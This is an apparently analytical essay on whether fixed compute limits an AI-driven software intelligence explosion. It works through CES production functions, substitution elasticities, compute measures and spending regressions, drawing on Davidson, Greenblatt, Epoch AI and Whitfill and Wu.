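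In the first row, the index is slightly off even with the correct later share. When σ is 0.5, labor's share falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the average of the starting and ending shares is too high. Chaining would correct this, but it requires the shares at the points in between, which are also unknown.

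## CES aggregation and the ceiling set by fixed compute

To predict the spending shares after a large rise in labor, a forecaster has to assume how readily labor and compute replace each other. Most do this with a CES function, which has one more parameter than Cobb-Douglas:

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter, ρ, is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ:

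ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

So σ = 0.5 is the same as ρ = −1, and σ = 2 is the same as ρ = 0.5.

σ describes how a laboratory responds to prices. With w for the price of labor and p for the price of compute, the first-order conditions for the cheapest mix give

K/L = [γ/(1 − γ) · w/p]^σ

If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, the laboratory uses about σ% more compute per unit of labor. When σ is below 1, this increase is smaller than the price change, so compute takes a smaller share of the budget as it gets cheaper relative to labor.

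### Three special cases

Suppose that K and L are multiples of the running example's present inputs, so both start at 1, and that γ is two thirds.

If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and R = γK + (1 − γ)L. A fixed amount of labor always makes up for a lost unit of compute. Ten times the labor raises R fourfold. The laboratory could also do a third of its research with no compute, which is absurd for a field that depends on experiments.

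If ρ is 0, the formula involves dividing by zero, so the result has to come from a limit. For small ρ, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln K, and the same holds for L. The bracket is then close to 1 + ρ·[γ·ln K + (1 − γ)·ln L]. The log of the bracket is roughly ρ times the weighted average of the logs, and the exponent 1/ρ cancels that ρ:

ln R = γ·ln K + (1 − γ)·ln L

This is Cobb-Douglas.

As ρ goes to minus infinity, R approaches the smaller of K and L, whatever the weight γ. The laboratory then needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, and extra researchers add nothing unless it also gets more chips.

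### Deriving the ceiling

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. With unlimited labor, only the compute term is left:

R → (γ·K^ρ)^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ)·K

R starts at 1 and K stays at 1, so labor alone can multiply research input by at most γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ρ = −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. At the running example's γ of two thirds, the ceilings fall to 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6 and 1.5^2.5 ≈ 2.8.

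| Compute weight γ | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Greenblatt's split) | 2,900 | 54 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.67 (running example) | 58 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 (top of the likely range for OpenAI) | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The weight γ matters about as much as ρ, although people argue mostly about ρ. At ρ = −0.2, raising γ from 0.50 to 0.85 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 2.3, a larger drop than moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.4 produces at equal weights.

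The amount of labor needed to get near the ceiling also depends on ρ. In the running example, reaching half the ceiling takes about 430 times the labor if ρ is −0.2, but only three times if ρ is −0.4.

The ceiling applies to research input R, but the speed of software progress depends on R^λ. If the parallelization penalty λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on R limits the speedup to 5.7. CES is also symmetric, so research input has a ceiling when compute is unlimited and staff is fixed. That ceiling is (1 − γ)^(1/ρ), or 243 at ρ = −0.2 in the running example.

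### Why the weight depends on units and dates

The derivation assumed that both inputs start at 1. With other units, γ has a different value and no longer equals compute's share of spending. For a laboratory that minimizes costs, the share is

s_K = γ·K^ρ / [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]

Suppose the running example's $100 million for labor pays 100 people, and its $200 million for compute buys 100 million chip-hours at $2 each. Let ρ be −0.4. To make s_K come out at two thirds, γ has to be:

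| Unit of compute | K | L | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.998 |
| Thousands of chip-hours | 100,000 | 100 | 0.969 |
| Millions of chip-hours | 100 | 100 | 0.667 |

All three rows describe the same laboratory. A forecaster who put 0.998 into the ceiling formula would wrongly conclude that unlimited labor raises research input by half a percent. The opposite mistake, combining a γ of two thirds with raw chip-hours, implies that compute is less than 1% of spending and gives a ceiling of about 180,000. Cobb-Douglas doesn't have this problem.

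The standard remedy is to normalize the function, dividing each quantity by its value at a baseline date, marked 0:

R/R₀ = [s₀·(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − s₀)·(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The units cancel, and the weight s₀ is the elasticity of research input with respect to compute at the baseline. A forecaster can estimate s₀ from spending. The ceiling is s₀^(1/ρ) times research input at the baseline.

The CES weight is still valid only for the date at which it was set. Suppose the laboratory in the running example quadruples its compute and doubles its staff. With ρ = −0.4, compute's elasticity falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The ceiling on research input was 2.8 times its level at the original date, and is now 3.6 times its level at the new date. Adding labor would help more than before because labor has become scarcer relative to compute.

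Greenblatt used an extreme case to show how much the baseline matters. In it, one person, Bob, does all the AI research with today's compute and thinks ten times slower than a normal employee. If Bob applied the usual weights to his own case, he would conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make his work only a few times faster, yet real AI companies are already far faster than he is.

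A normalized function avoids this contradiction. If Bob replaced the running example's 100 people, labor would be a thousandth of its present level and compute's elasticity would be 0.11. Unlimited labor could then make research about 240 times faster than it is with Bob alone, which is above the actual laboratory's 86 times. The example is therefore consistent with CES and shows that a ceiling depends on what each input adds today.

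Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* assumes equal weights for labor and compute. Davidson defended this on the grounds that AI companies pay researchers very high salaries and those researchers also want more compute, so neither input can be close to useless. That argument rules out weights near 0 or 1, but it doesn't favor 0.5 over the 0.7 to 0.85 that OpenAI's spending suggests.

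### Where the assumed elasticities come from

The most cited value of σ comes from factories. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated how readily capital and labor replace each other in US manufacturing. They started from data on individual plants and added two effects: plants changing their own mix of machines and workers, and production moving between plants that use different mixes. They found an elasticity of about 0.7, stable since 1970. In the published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021) give a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline over time. With equal weights, the top of that range implies a ceiling of 5.0 and the bottom a ceiling of 2.0. (Forecasters often round the ρ for 0.7 from −0.43 to −0.4, which raises the ceiling from 5.0 to 5.7.)

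Epoch AI's newsletter *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* brought the 0.7 elasticity of substitution into the debate about AI. It acknowledges that there is no good estimate of the elasticity between experiments and insight in AI research, and offers manufacturing as one example of how inputs complement each other elsewhere. It argues that at 0.7, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

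Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI got that figure, but one possible derivation uses the Jones equation, in which the growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to A^(−β)·R^λ, where R is research input. If R can't rise above C times its current level, growth can stay above today's rate only until A has risen by a factor of C^r, where r is the returns to research. With C at 5.0 and r at 1, growth falls back to today's rate after a fivefold improvement in efficiency. For growth to stay above today's rate beyond a tenfold improvement, r must be above about 1.4.

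Epoch AI also mentions that decades of automating programming and laboratory work had not produced an explosion of progress. This suggests that research tasks complement one another, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it isn't direct evidence about whether labor and experiments do. Tadepalli notes that AI companies have since reported that AI speeds up their own research.

Another common value, 0.61, comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the whole economy. Its default ρ is −0.65, within an allowed range of −5 to −0.2. The default is based on a survey of estimates by Knoblach and colleagues, who put the long-run elasticity for the aggregate economy between 0.45 and 0.87. *GATE* converts these to ρ values of −1.22 and −0.15 and takes roughly the midpoint (the exact midpoint is −0.69). The converted range is practically the same as the range of economic estimates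 that Davidson discusses.

In *GATE*, however, the elasticity describes substitution between labor tasks. Its documentation gives an example with ρ = −0.5, in which labor becomes unlimited for a third of the tasks and total output rises to 2.25 times its original level. This matches the ceiling formula, (2/3)^(1/−0.5), with two thirds as the share of tasks that AI doesn't do. People's limited time sets this ceiling, so it rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks. A ceiling set by a fixed stock of chips would remain even if AI could do all the labor.

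Tadepalli likewise uses 0.61 as the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. That model leaves out experiment compute, so this value is not the elasticity between L and K.

| σ | ρ | What replaces what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | Capital and labor in US manufacturing | Plant data, Oberfield and Raval |
| 0.61 | −0.65 | Different labor tasks in the whole economy | Midpoint of economy-wide estimates, *GATE* |
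| 0.61 | −0.64 | Different tasks within AI research | Assumption, Tadepalli |
| 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | Labor and compute in AI research | Davidson's judgment |

Only the last row is about the two inputs of the research index, and it doesn't come from fitting a function to data. Whitfill and Wu did estimate σ from AI companies' data, but their results depend heavily on how they measured compute.

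### Davidson's case for weaker complementarity

Davidson gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in the rest of the economy. One is that inputs become easier to substitute as producers have time to adapt. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well until it reorganizes, so short-run estimates show strong complementarity. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses gradually invent methods suited to whichever input is plentiful, which would bring the long-run elasticity close to 1. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

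This is plausible for planning and coding, but new methods would also need testing, which takes compute. The economic evidence is mixed, because the estimates *GATE* draws on, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, are already long-run estimates and are all below 1.

The data also cover very little of the relevant range. According to Davidson, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold in economic studies, whereas automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any ceiling calculated from σ = 0.7, though σ outside the observed range could just as well be lower (stronger complementarity) as higher.

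Another argument is that economic estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. At equal weights and ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labor could not raise research input sixfold. Either the guess is too high, the ceiling is too low, or better researchers can do something that no number of average ones could.

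Davidson's main argument infers ρ from how large the maximum speedup could plausibly be with compute fixed. After talking with AI researchers, he considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With unlimited labor, a company could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones and optimize every part of its software, whereas a washing machine factory has few options like these. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

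These thresholds depend on his equal weights:

| Maximum speedup is at least | ρ must be above, if γ = 0.50 | ρ must be above, if γ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| 30 times | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Someone who shares Davidson's view of the maximum speedup but takes the weights from spending must therefore assume even weaker complementarity than he does. The argument is also only as reliable as the guess about the maximum speedup, and Davidson says that a skeptic could accept a low one.

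He also argues that AI research has many possible routes to progress, such as better training data or better tools built around existing models. CES treats compute as essential to all of them. If even one route needs little compute, researchers will shift toward it as labor becomes plentiful. This seems right as long as that route keeps yielding improvements.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He expects compute limits to matter little early on, when total labor is 10 to 1,000 times what people supply, if ρ is in his preferred range of −0.2 to 0. But with equal weights on labor and compute, a thousandfold rise in labor multiplies research input by 32 if ρ is 0 and by 10 if ρ is −0.2, a threefold difference within that range.

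The difference is much greater over the full five orders of magnitude. At ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, growth falls back to today's rate once A has risen by a factor of 32^r. If r is 1, that is only a 32-fold improvement. A 100,000-fold improvement within a year would require an r above 3. Davidson's scenario therefore requires a ρ quite close to zero, or experiments that need less compute as algorithms improve, which he also expects.

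### The orders-of-magnitude objection

Greenblatt argued that the history of AI is hard to reconcile with a ρ of −0.4. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made neural networks popular, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on frontier AI research grew by three or perhaps four. If the two inputs were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit at some point.

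The share formula shows how severe the problem is. Compute per unit of labor rose 10,000 to 100,000 times. Suppose the higher figure is right and labor's elasticity is a third today. The same function then implies the following for 2012:

| ρ | Labor's elasticity in 2012 | Most that unlimited labor could have multiplied R in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.14 | 4.3 times |
| −0.2 | 0.05 | 1.3 times |
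| −0.4 | 0.005 | 1.01 times |

At ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers in 2012 would have raised research input by only about 1%, which Greenblatt found hard to believe. Assuming instead that the inputs were balanced in 2012 doesn't solve the problem, because compute's elasticity today would then be about 0.01, and AI companies would be wasting most of their research budgets.

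Greenblatt added that when σ is below 1, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper. He thought this was clearly false of AI companies.

Another participant in the discussion replied that the ratio of compute to labor is, by itself, weak evidence about σ. Compute became far cheaper over those years while wages rose, so laboratories would have bought more compute per researcher at almost any σ. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in relative prices.

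That is the right test, but a low σ for raw compute still fails it. Suppose compute became a thousand times cheaper relative to labor. This assumption favors a low σ, because a gain of 45% a year in performance per dollar comes to only about 125 times over 13 years, and researchers' pay would have to rise eightfold to supply the rest. At σ = 0.7, a cost-minimizing laboratory would then use 1,000^0.7, or about 126, times as much compute per unit of labor. The actual increase was at least 80 times larger.

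A defender of low σ could also argue that better tools made researchers productive enough for effective labor to keep up with compute. Each researcher would have had to become at least 10,000 times as productive. Greenblatt thought effective labor had grown even less than headcount, because of the parallelization penalty.

Davidson accepted the core of the objection. He said it moved him further toward thinking that a simple CES function of labor and raw compute should have a ρ above −0.2. He thought the objection was weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less than raw compute.

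### A cap that doesn't depend on compute

Greenblatt suggested a different kind of function for people who still expect labor to run into a limit. In this function, more compute always speeds up research, and labor multiplies the result by a factor that eventually stops growing. Unlike in CES, the cap on that factor depends little on how much compute the laboratory has. This could happen if researchers eventually reach the best possible design for each experiment and use extra compute to make the experiments bigger.

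One function with this property, using the running example's weights, is

R = K^(2/3) · [2/3 + 1/3·L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

At today's inputs, this function's elasticities are two thirds for compute and one third for labor, and unlimited labor multiplies R by 7.6, just as in the CES function with ρ = −0.2. But after a hundredfold rise in compute with the same staff, unlimited labor could multiply R by 58 in the CES function and still by only 7.6 in this one. The elasticity of labor here depends only on the amount of labor, so labor doesn't become the bottleneck even if compute grows by eight orders of magnitude. Compute's share of spending also doesn't fall as chips get cheaper, which fits laboratories' behavior better than the CES function does.

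The drawback is the strange prediction that labor's elasticity falls as labor grows, even if compute grows just as fast. It falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if labor grows a hundredfold, and to 0.07 if it grows 10,000-fold. This implies that further labor eventually becomes worthless, which Greenblatt called somewhat crazy. Davidson found it less strange, because frontier training runs grow along with compute, and researchers may at some point learn nothing about very large models from very small experiments.

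Cunningham and colleagues work with the elasticity at a given moment instead of choosing a function, and they allow it to change. For instance, it may fall if AI capabilities improve faster than experiment compute grows. In their framework, AI progress can accelerate for a while and then slow down as a bottleneck takes effect. This requires fewer assumptions than CES, but it can't produce a ceiling from today's data, because a forecaster would have to know how the elasticity will change.

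## Raw, algorithm-adjusted and frontier-scaled compute

A fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research input only if chips are the bottleneck. Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the bottleneck is the number of experiments researchers can run, and that better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If so, research input could keep growing on the same chips. That depends on what kind of experiments researchers need, and forecasters have to take a position on this when they choose what to count as K.

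### Three measures of the compute input

Raw compute, K, is the number of operations available for experiments. It fits the assumption that a given experiment always takes the same number of operations. For example, researchers might test a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. At the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Better software may improve the resulting model, but it doesn't let the laboratory run the test more often. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses this measure, holding compute for experiments constant while AI labor grows in proportion to software.

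Algorithm-adjusted compute, A·K, suits experiments that need a model of a certain ability. For example, a new method of teaching models to correct their own code can only be tested on a model that already programs fairly well. When software efficiency A doubles, training such a model takes half as many operations, so the laboratory can run the test twice as often.

The near-frontier experiments measure, K/K_train, is experiment compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. It suits the view that results count only if they come from experiments close to the scale of the next frontier model. For example, a laboratory might always test a new architecture at 1% of frontier scale to check that training stays stable. If a frontier run takes 10^26 operations, the test takes 10^24. If the next frontier run is four times as large, the test will be too.

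Whitfill and Wu multiply this ratio by a factor x to account for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller runs. If runs at a thousandth of frontier scale give reliable answers, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect growth rates, but if researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, x rises, and so does the number of useful experiments.

The three measures can give very different accounts of the same year. Suppose the running example's laboratory doubles its staff, quadruples its experiment compute and triples its software efficiency, while the frontier training run also quadruples. With Cobb-Douglas weights and γ at two thirds:

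| Compute measure | Rise in the compute input | Rise in R | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, K | 4 times | 3.2 times | 0.95 |
| Algorithm-adjusted, A·K | 12 times | 6.6 times | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier, K/K_train | none | 1.3 times | 4.8 |

### Why the adjustment doesn't matter under Cobb-Douglas

The returns to research, r, fall from 0.95 to 0.58 when the laboratory counts A·K instead of K. Under Cobb-Douglas, both values lead to the same forecast, so the lower one is not a reason to expect less acceleration in AI progress.

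The adjusted index is the raw index multiplied by a power of A:

R_adj = (A·K)^γ · L^(1−γ) = A^γ · R

Its growth rate is therefore g_R + γ·g_A. With steady progress, r is g_A/g_R, so

r_adj = g_A/(g_R + γ·g_A) = r/(1 + γ·r)

The last step divides the top and bottom by g_R.

If AI does all the research labor on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and by the raw index progress accelerates if (1 − γ)·r is above 1. In the adjusted index, both inputs grow in proportion to A, and so does R_adj. Progress accelerates if r_adj is above 1. These are the same condition:

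r/(1 + γ·r) > 1 means r > 1 + γ·r, which means (1 − γ)·r > 1

With γ at 0.67, the growth rates for OpenAI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gave r ≈ 0.96 and a response to labor alone of about 0.32. The adjusted r is 0.96/(1 + 0.67 × 0.96), or about 0.58, which is also below 1. The predicted slowdown is the same whichever index the forecaster uses. If λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate by 39%.

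An adjusted figure of 0.58 isn't meaningfully closer to an explosion than 0.32. r_adj can never exceed 1/γ (1.5 here), however high r is, so its scale is compressed. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would rise from 0.96 to 2.0, but r_adj would rise only from 0.58 to 0.86.

Dividing by the frontier run changes the forecast, even under Cobb-Douglas. In the table above, the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, so under this index, all the progress comes from the extra staff. If chips and the frontier run both stay fixed in the future, the response to labor alone is a third of 4.8, or 1.58, the same as when counting only researchers, and progress accelerates. In estimating r, Davidson treated growth in experiment compute as a reason to lower the estimate, but a weaker one because the number of near-frontier experiments hadn't grown, and his median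 was about 3.

### Counting software progress twice

In the adjusted index, A is both an input to research and its output. This isn't wrong in itself, since better software may reduce the compute that experiments need, but it makes two mistakes easy.

One mistake is to estimate r with raw compute and then forecast with adjusted compute. Suppose a forecaster finds that r is 1.2 using K, then reasons that better algorithms will double both AI labor and experiments, and concludes that progress will accelerate because 1.2 is above 1. But if software improvements also reduced the compute needed per experiment in the past, past research input grew faster than the raw index shows. The forecaster should instead compare 1 with r_adj, which is 0.67.

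The other comes from errors in A, which now affect both sides of the calculation. Suppose a laboratory's staff and chips don't change, and its software improves only because it copies published academic work. Its adjusted input grows by γ·g_A, so r_adj is 1/γ, or 1.5. That is above the threshold, although the laboratory's own research contributed nothing. With raw compute, the calculation would divide by zero, so the forecaster would notice the problem.

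### With complements, the measure decides the outcome

If labor and compute are complements, the choice between K and A·K stops being a matter of bookkeeping. With raw compute, research input can't rise above the CES ceiling. With adjusted compute, let N be the number of AI researchers that the laboratory's chips could run using today's software. As software improves, the inputs are A·K and A·N, and constant returns to scale give

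F(A·K, A·N) = A·F(K, N)

Research input therefore rises in proportion to A, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The next table uses the running example with ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling is 2.8.

| Rise in software efficiency and AI labor | Rise in R, raw compute | Rise in R, algorithm-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 2.3 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 1,000 times |

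Users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed this after Whitfill and Wu posted their study there. Whitfill and Wu had found that when research labor and compute are complements and the stock of chips is fixed, software progress explodes only if β is below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They thought this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

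Davidson replied that doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments as well as twice as much AI labor. If λ is 1, progress then accelerates whenever β is below 1, a much weaker requirement. He added that this would at first be an explosion in efficiency, giving the laboratory more and more AI researchers that it could later put to work on a more capable system.

Another participant doubted that experiments would become more efficient as fast as AI labor does. Whitfill worked out what happens if the two improve separately, and found that if they are complements, the slower one limits overall progress. An explosion then requires high enough returns to research in both, unless ideas for making AI labor more efficient become easier to find. Whitfill said this changed his mind about how much the elasticity of substitution matters, since the elasticity makes a difference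 only when one kind of efficiency would explode and the other wouldn't.

For instance, if AI labor became 100 times cheaper and experiments only 10 times cheaper, research input in the running example would rise by a factor of 17.5, compared with the factor of 2.3 that raw compute allows.

There is good reason to expect a gap of this kind, because most experiments involve training, while AIs doing research mostly generate text, and some algorithms help only with generating text. One is multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces how much memory a model needs while it generates text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original tests it made text generation about 12 times faster and left training speed almost unchanged. The gap may narrow as more experiments come to involve generating text.

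The adjustment that removes the ceiling also changes the evidence on σ. Whitfill acknowledged that if better algorithms make experiments cheaper, the study had understated how far the price of compute fell. Correcting for this lowered its estimate of σ from 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are substitutes, to 0.89, which implies that they are mild complements.

Even without the ceiling, acceleration requires r_adj to be above 1. At Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for staff and compute, that would take software progress of more than thirtyfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

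### When experiments have to keep up with the frontier

Whitfill also pointed out that Davidson's argument fails if K counts near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms make an experiment go further, but they do the same for the frontier run that the experiment has to resemble:

(A·K)/(A·K_train) = K/K_train

The efficiency gain cancels out. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed frontier run, the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change, so the ceiling returns.

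The cancellation assumes that the laboratory uses better software to train a better frontier model. Whitfill suggested that it might instead keep training models of the same ability with less and less compute. K_train would then fall as A rises, and K/K_train would grow exactly as fast as A·K. A participant in the exchange agreed that this could work for a while. The drawback is that the laboratory's AI researchers would become more numerous but no smarter, at least until it trained a more capable model. It would then have to find out whether its improvements still work in a much more capable model.

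Davidson had already given two answers to the near-frontier objection. Researchers might manage with experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute, which means a rising x. However, x would have to rise as fast as A to restore the adjusted index in full, so a hundredfold improvement in software would require reliable conclusions from runs a hundred times smaller relative to the frontier. That would be hard, because the smallest test models in the Olmix work were already unreliable. But AI systems might extrapolate better than people do. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but thought that abundant AI labor could get more out of it through better designs and smaller runs.

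The other answer is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Davidson argues that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, objects that even "small" experiments have become huge. A test on a few hundred H100s is small next to training GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. On this view, the growing absolute size of experiments kept progress from slowing, and with a fixed stock of chips that growth would stop. This is a fair objection to Davidson's use of the history, but it supports raw compute as the measure more than K/K_train, because it attributes the progress to the number of operations, whatever fraction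 of the frontier they represented.

### Do small experiments find the algorithms that matter?

Josephson's article draws on a study by Sanderson and colleagues, who divided algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time, and measured how much less training compute each changed model needed to match the unmodified one. A figure of 2 means the changed model needed half as much.

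| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They classify the last two as compute-dependent because both were harmful in the smaller model but only slightly so in the larger one. They estimate from published results that advances they didn't test this way brought much bigger gains, such as 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, which would make an explosion on fixed hardware harder to achieve.

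The experiments support this only weakly. The two models differ in size by a factor of about two, and neither attention method produced a gain at either size. Some of the figures are inconsistent, because both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified model in the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's own definition. The supposedly compute-independent changes also lost much of their advantage in the larger model, so a laboratory that relied on the smaller one would have overestimated their benefit.

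A critic replying to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* made the more basic objection that a laboratory with limited compute needs small runs to predict a gain at large scale, but the gain can be smaller in those runs. The original papers on the Transformer, on multi-query attention and on mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) had final runs of around 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than frontier runs in 2025. The critic accepted that such large single advances are probably easier to spot than typical ones, and that companies' unpublished methods may be much harder to predict.

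Attempts to predict the results of large training runs from small ones have had mixed success. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. But Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good in small runs disappoint in large ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides better measurements of how gains in compute efficiency change with scale. It compares a modern Transformer with an early-style one, without several later improvements, and with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, using models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The improvements that were removed and tested one by one gave a combined gain of less than 10 times, and the proportional gain from the early-style Transformer to the modern one was about the same at every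 scale. But the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one.

They then extended these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
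| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 operations, total algorithmic progress over the period may have been only about 20-fold.

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude for the LSTM, and Epoch AI calls it heroic. A slightly different slope would change the total considerably, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. But this doubt also applies to Davidson's position, because researchers on a fixed stock of chips would have to rely on similar inferences, such as predicting the Transformer's advantage at 10^22 operations from models with a few million parameters. Someone who rejects the 352-fold figure because small runs can't establish it should also hesitate to assume that x can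 keep rising.

### When growth in training compute looks like software progress

Scale dependence also affects r, because measured software progress then includes gains from growth in training compute as well as from research. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year (0.49 in log terms) when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The LSTM-based measure can therefore rise without any new invention, as long as training runs keep growing.

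A forecaster who uses such a measure credits research with the effect of larger training runs. Suppose half of the 1.1 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation came from running existing algorithms at larger scale. Then g_A is 0.55, r falls from 0.96 to 0.48, and the response to labor alone falls from 0.32 to 0.16. The error enters the adjusted index twice, because the inflated A also makes experiments appear to need less compute than they do.

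Epoch AI concludes that estimates of r are too high for this reason, although underestimates of the speed of software progress bias them downward. Davidson raises the related worry that every increase in hardware may have given researchers a new supply of easy discoveries, in the form of algorithms that work only at the new scale, and that this supply would run out on a fixed stock of chips.

Gains from better data may depend less on scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations per run. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs and training methods. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could probably find many such data improvements just by trying them out, which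 lends some support to the view that experiments using little compute will be enough.

Patel and Han caution that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity and can learn from a bigger, messier dataset. They also think their small runs miss some of the gains from better model designs, many of which exist to keep large training runs stable. Ho and Whitfill call for scaling experiments to measure how well results from small runs carry over to large ones. But testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organizations could do it.

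## Estimating how easily labor and compute replace each other

Few organizations can test algorithms at frontier scale, but outsiders can estimate how much labor and compute AI companies buy and what they pay for each. These estimates provide evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. When compute gets cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes costs uses more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more.

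### The price regression

With w for pay and p for the price of compute, the cheapest mix under a CES function is

K/L = [γ/(1 − γ) · w/p]^σ

Taking logs gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ·ln(w/p)

This is a straight line with slope σ. A forecaster can plot the log of compute per researcher against the log of pay relative to the price of compute, and fit a line by regression.

Suppose the price of compute halves for the running example's laboratory, while pay stays the same:

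| σ | Rise in compute per researcher | Compute's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 times | 0.80 |

When compute gets cheaper, its share of spending falls from the initial 0.67 if labor and compute are complements and rises if they are substitutes, so even rough spending data can show whether σ is below or above 1. This works only if nothing else changed the mix of labor and compute. If researchers also adopted methods that need more compute, then γ, the weight on compute, rose too, and a forecaster who ignored this would wrongly attribute the extra compute use to the lower price.

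### Four laboratories, 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu ran this regression on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. Their data are:

- **Labor:** total headcount, from PitchBook.
- **Pay:** company accounts where available, and otherwise estimates for a mid-level research scientist.
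- **Training compute:** Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models, added up by year. If a company released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure.
- **Research compute:** one third of training compute, for every company and year. The ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.
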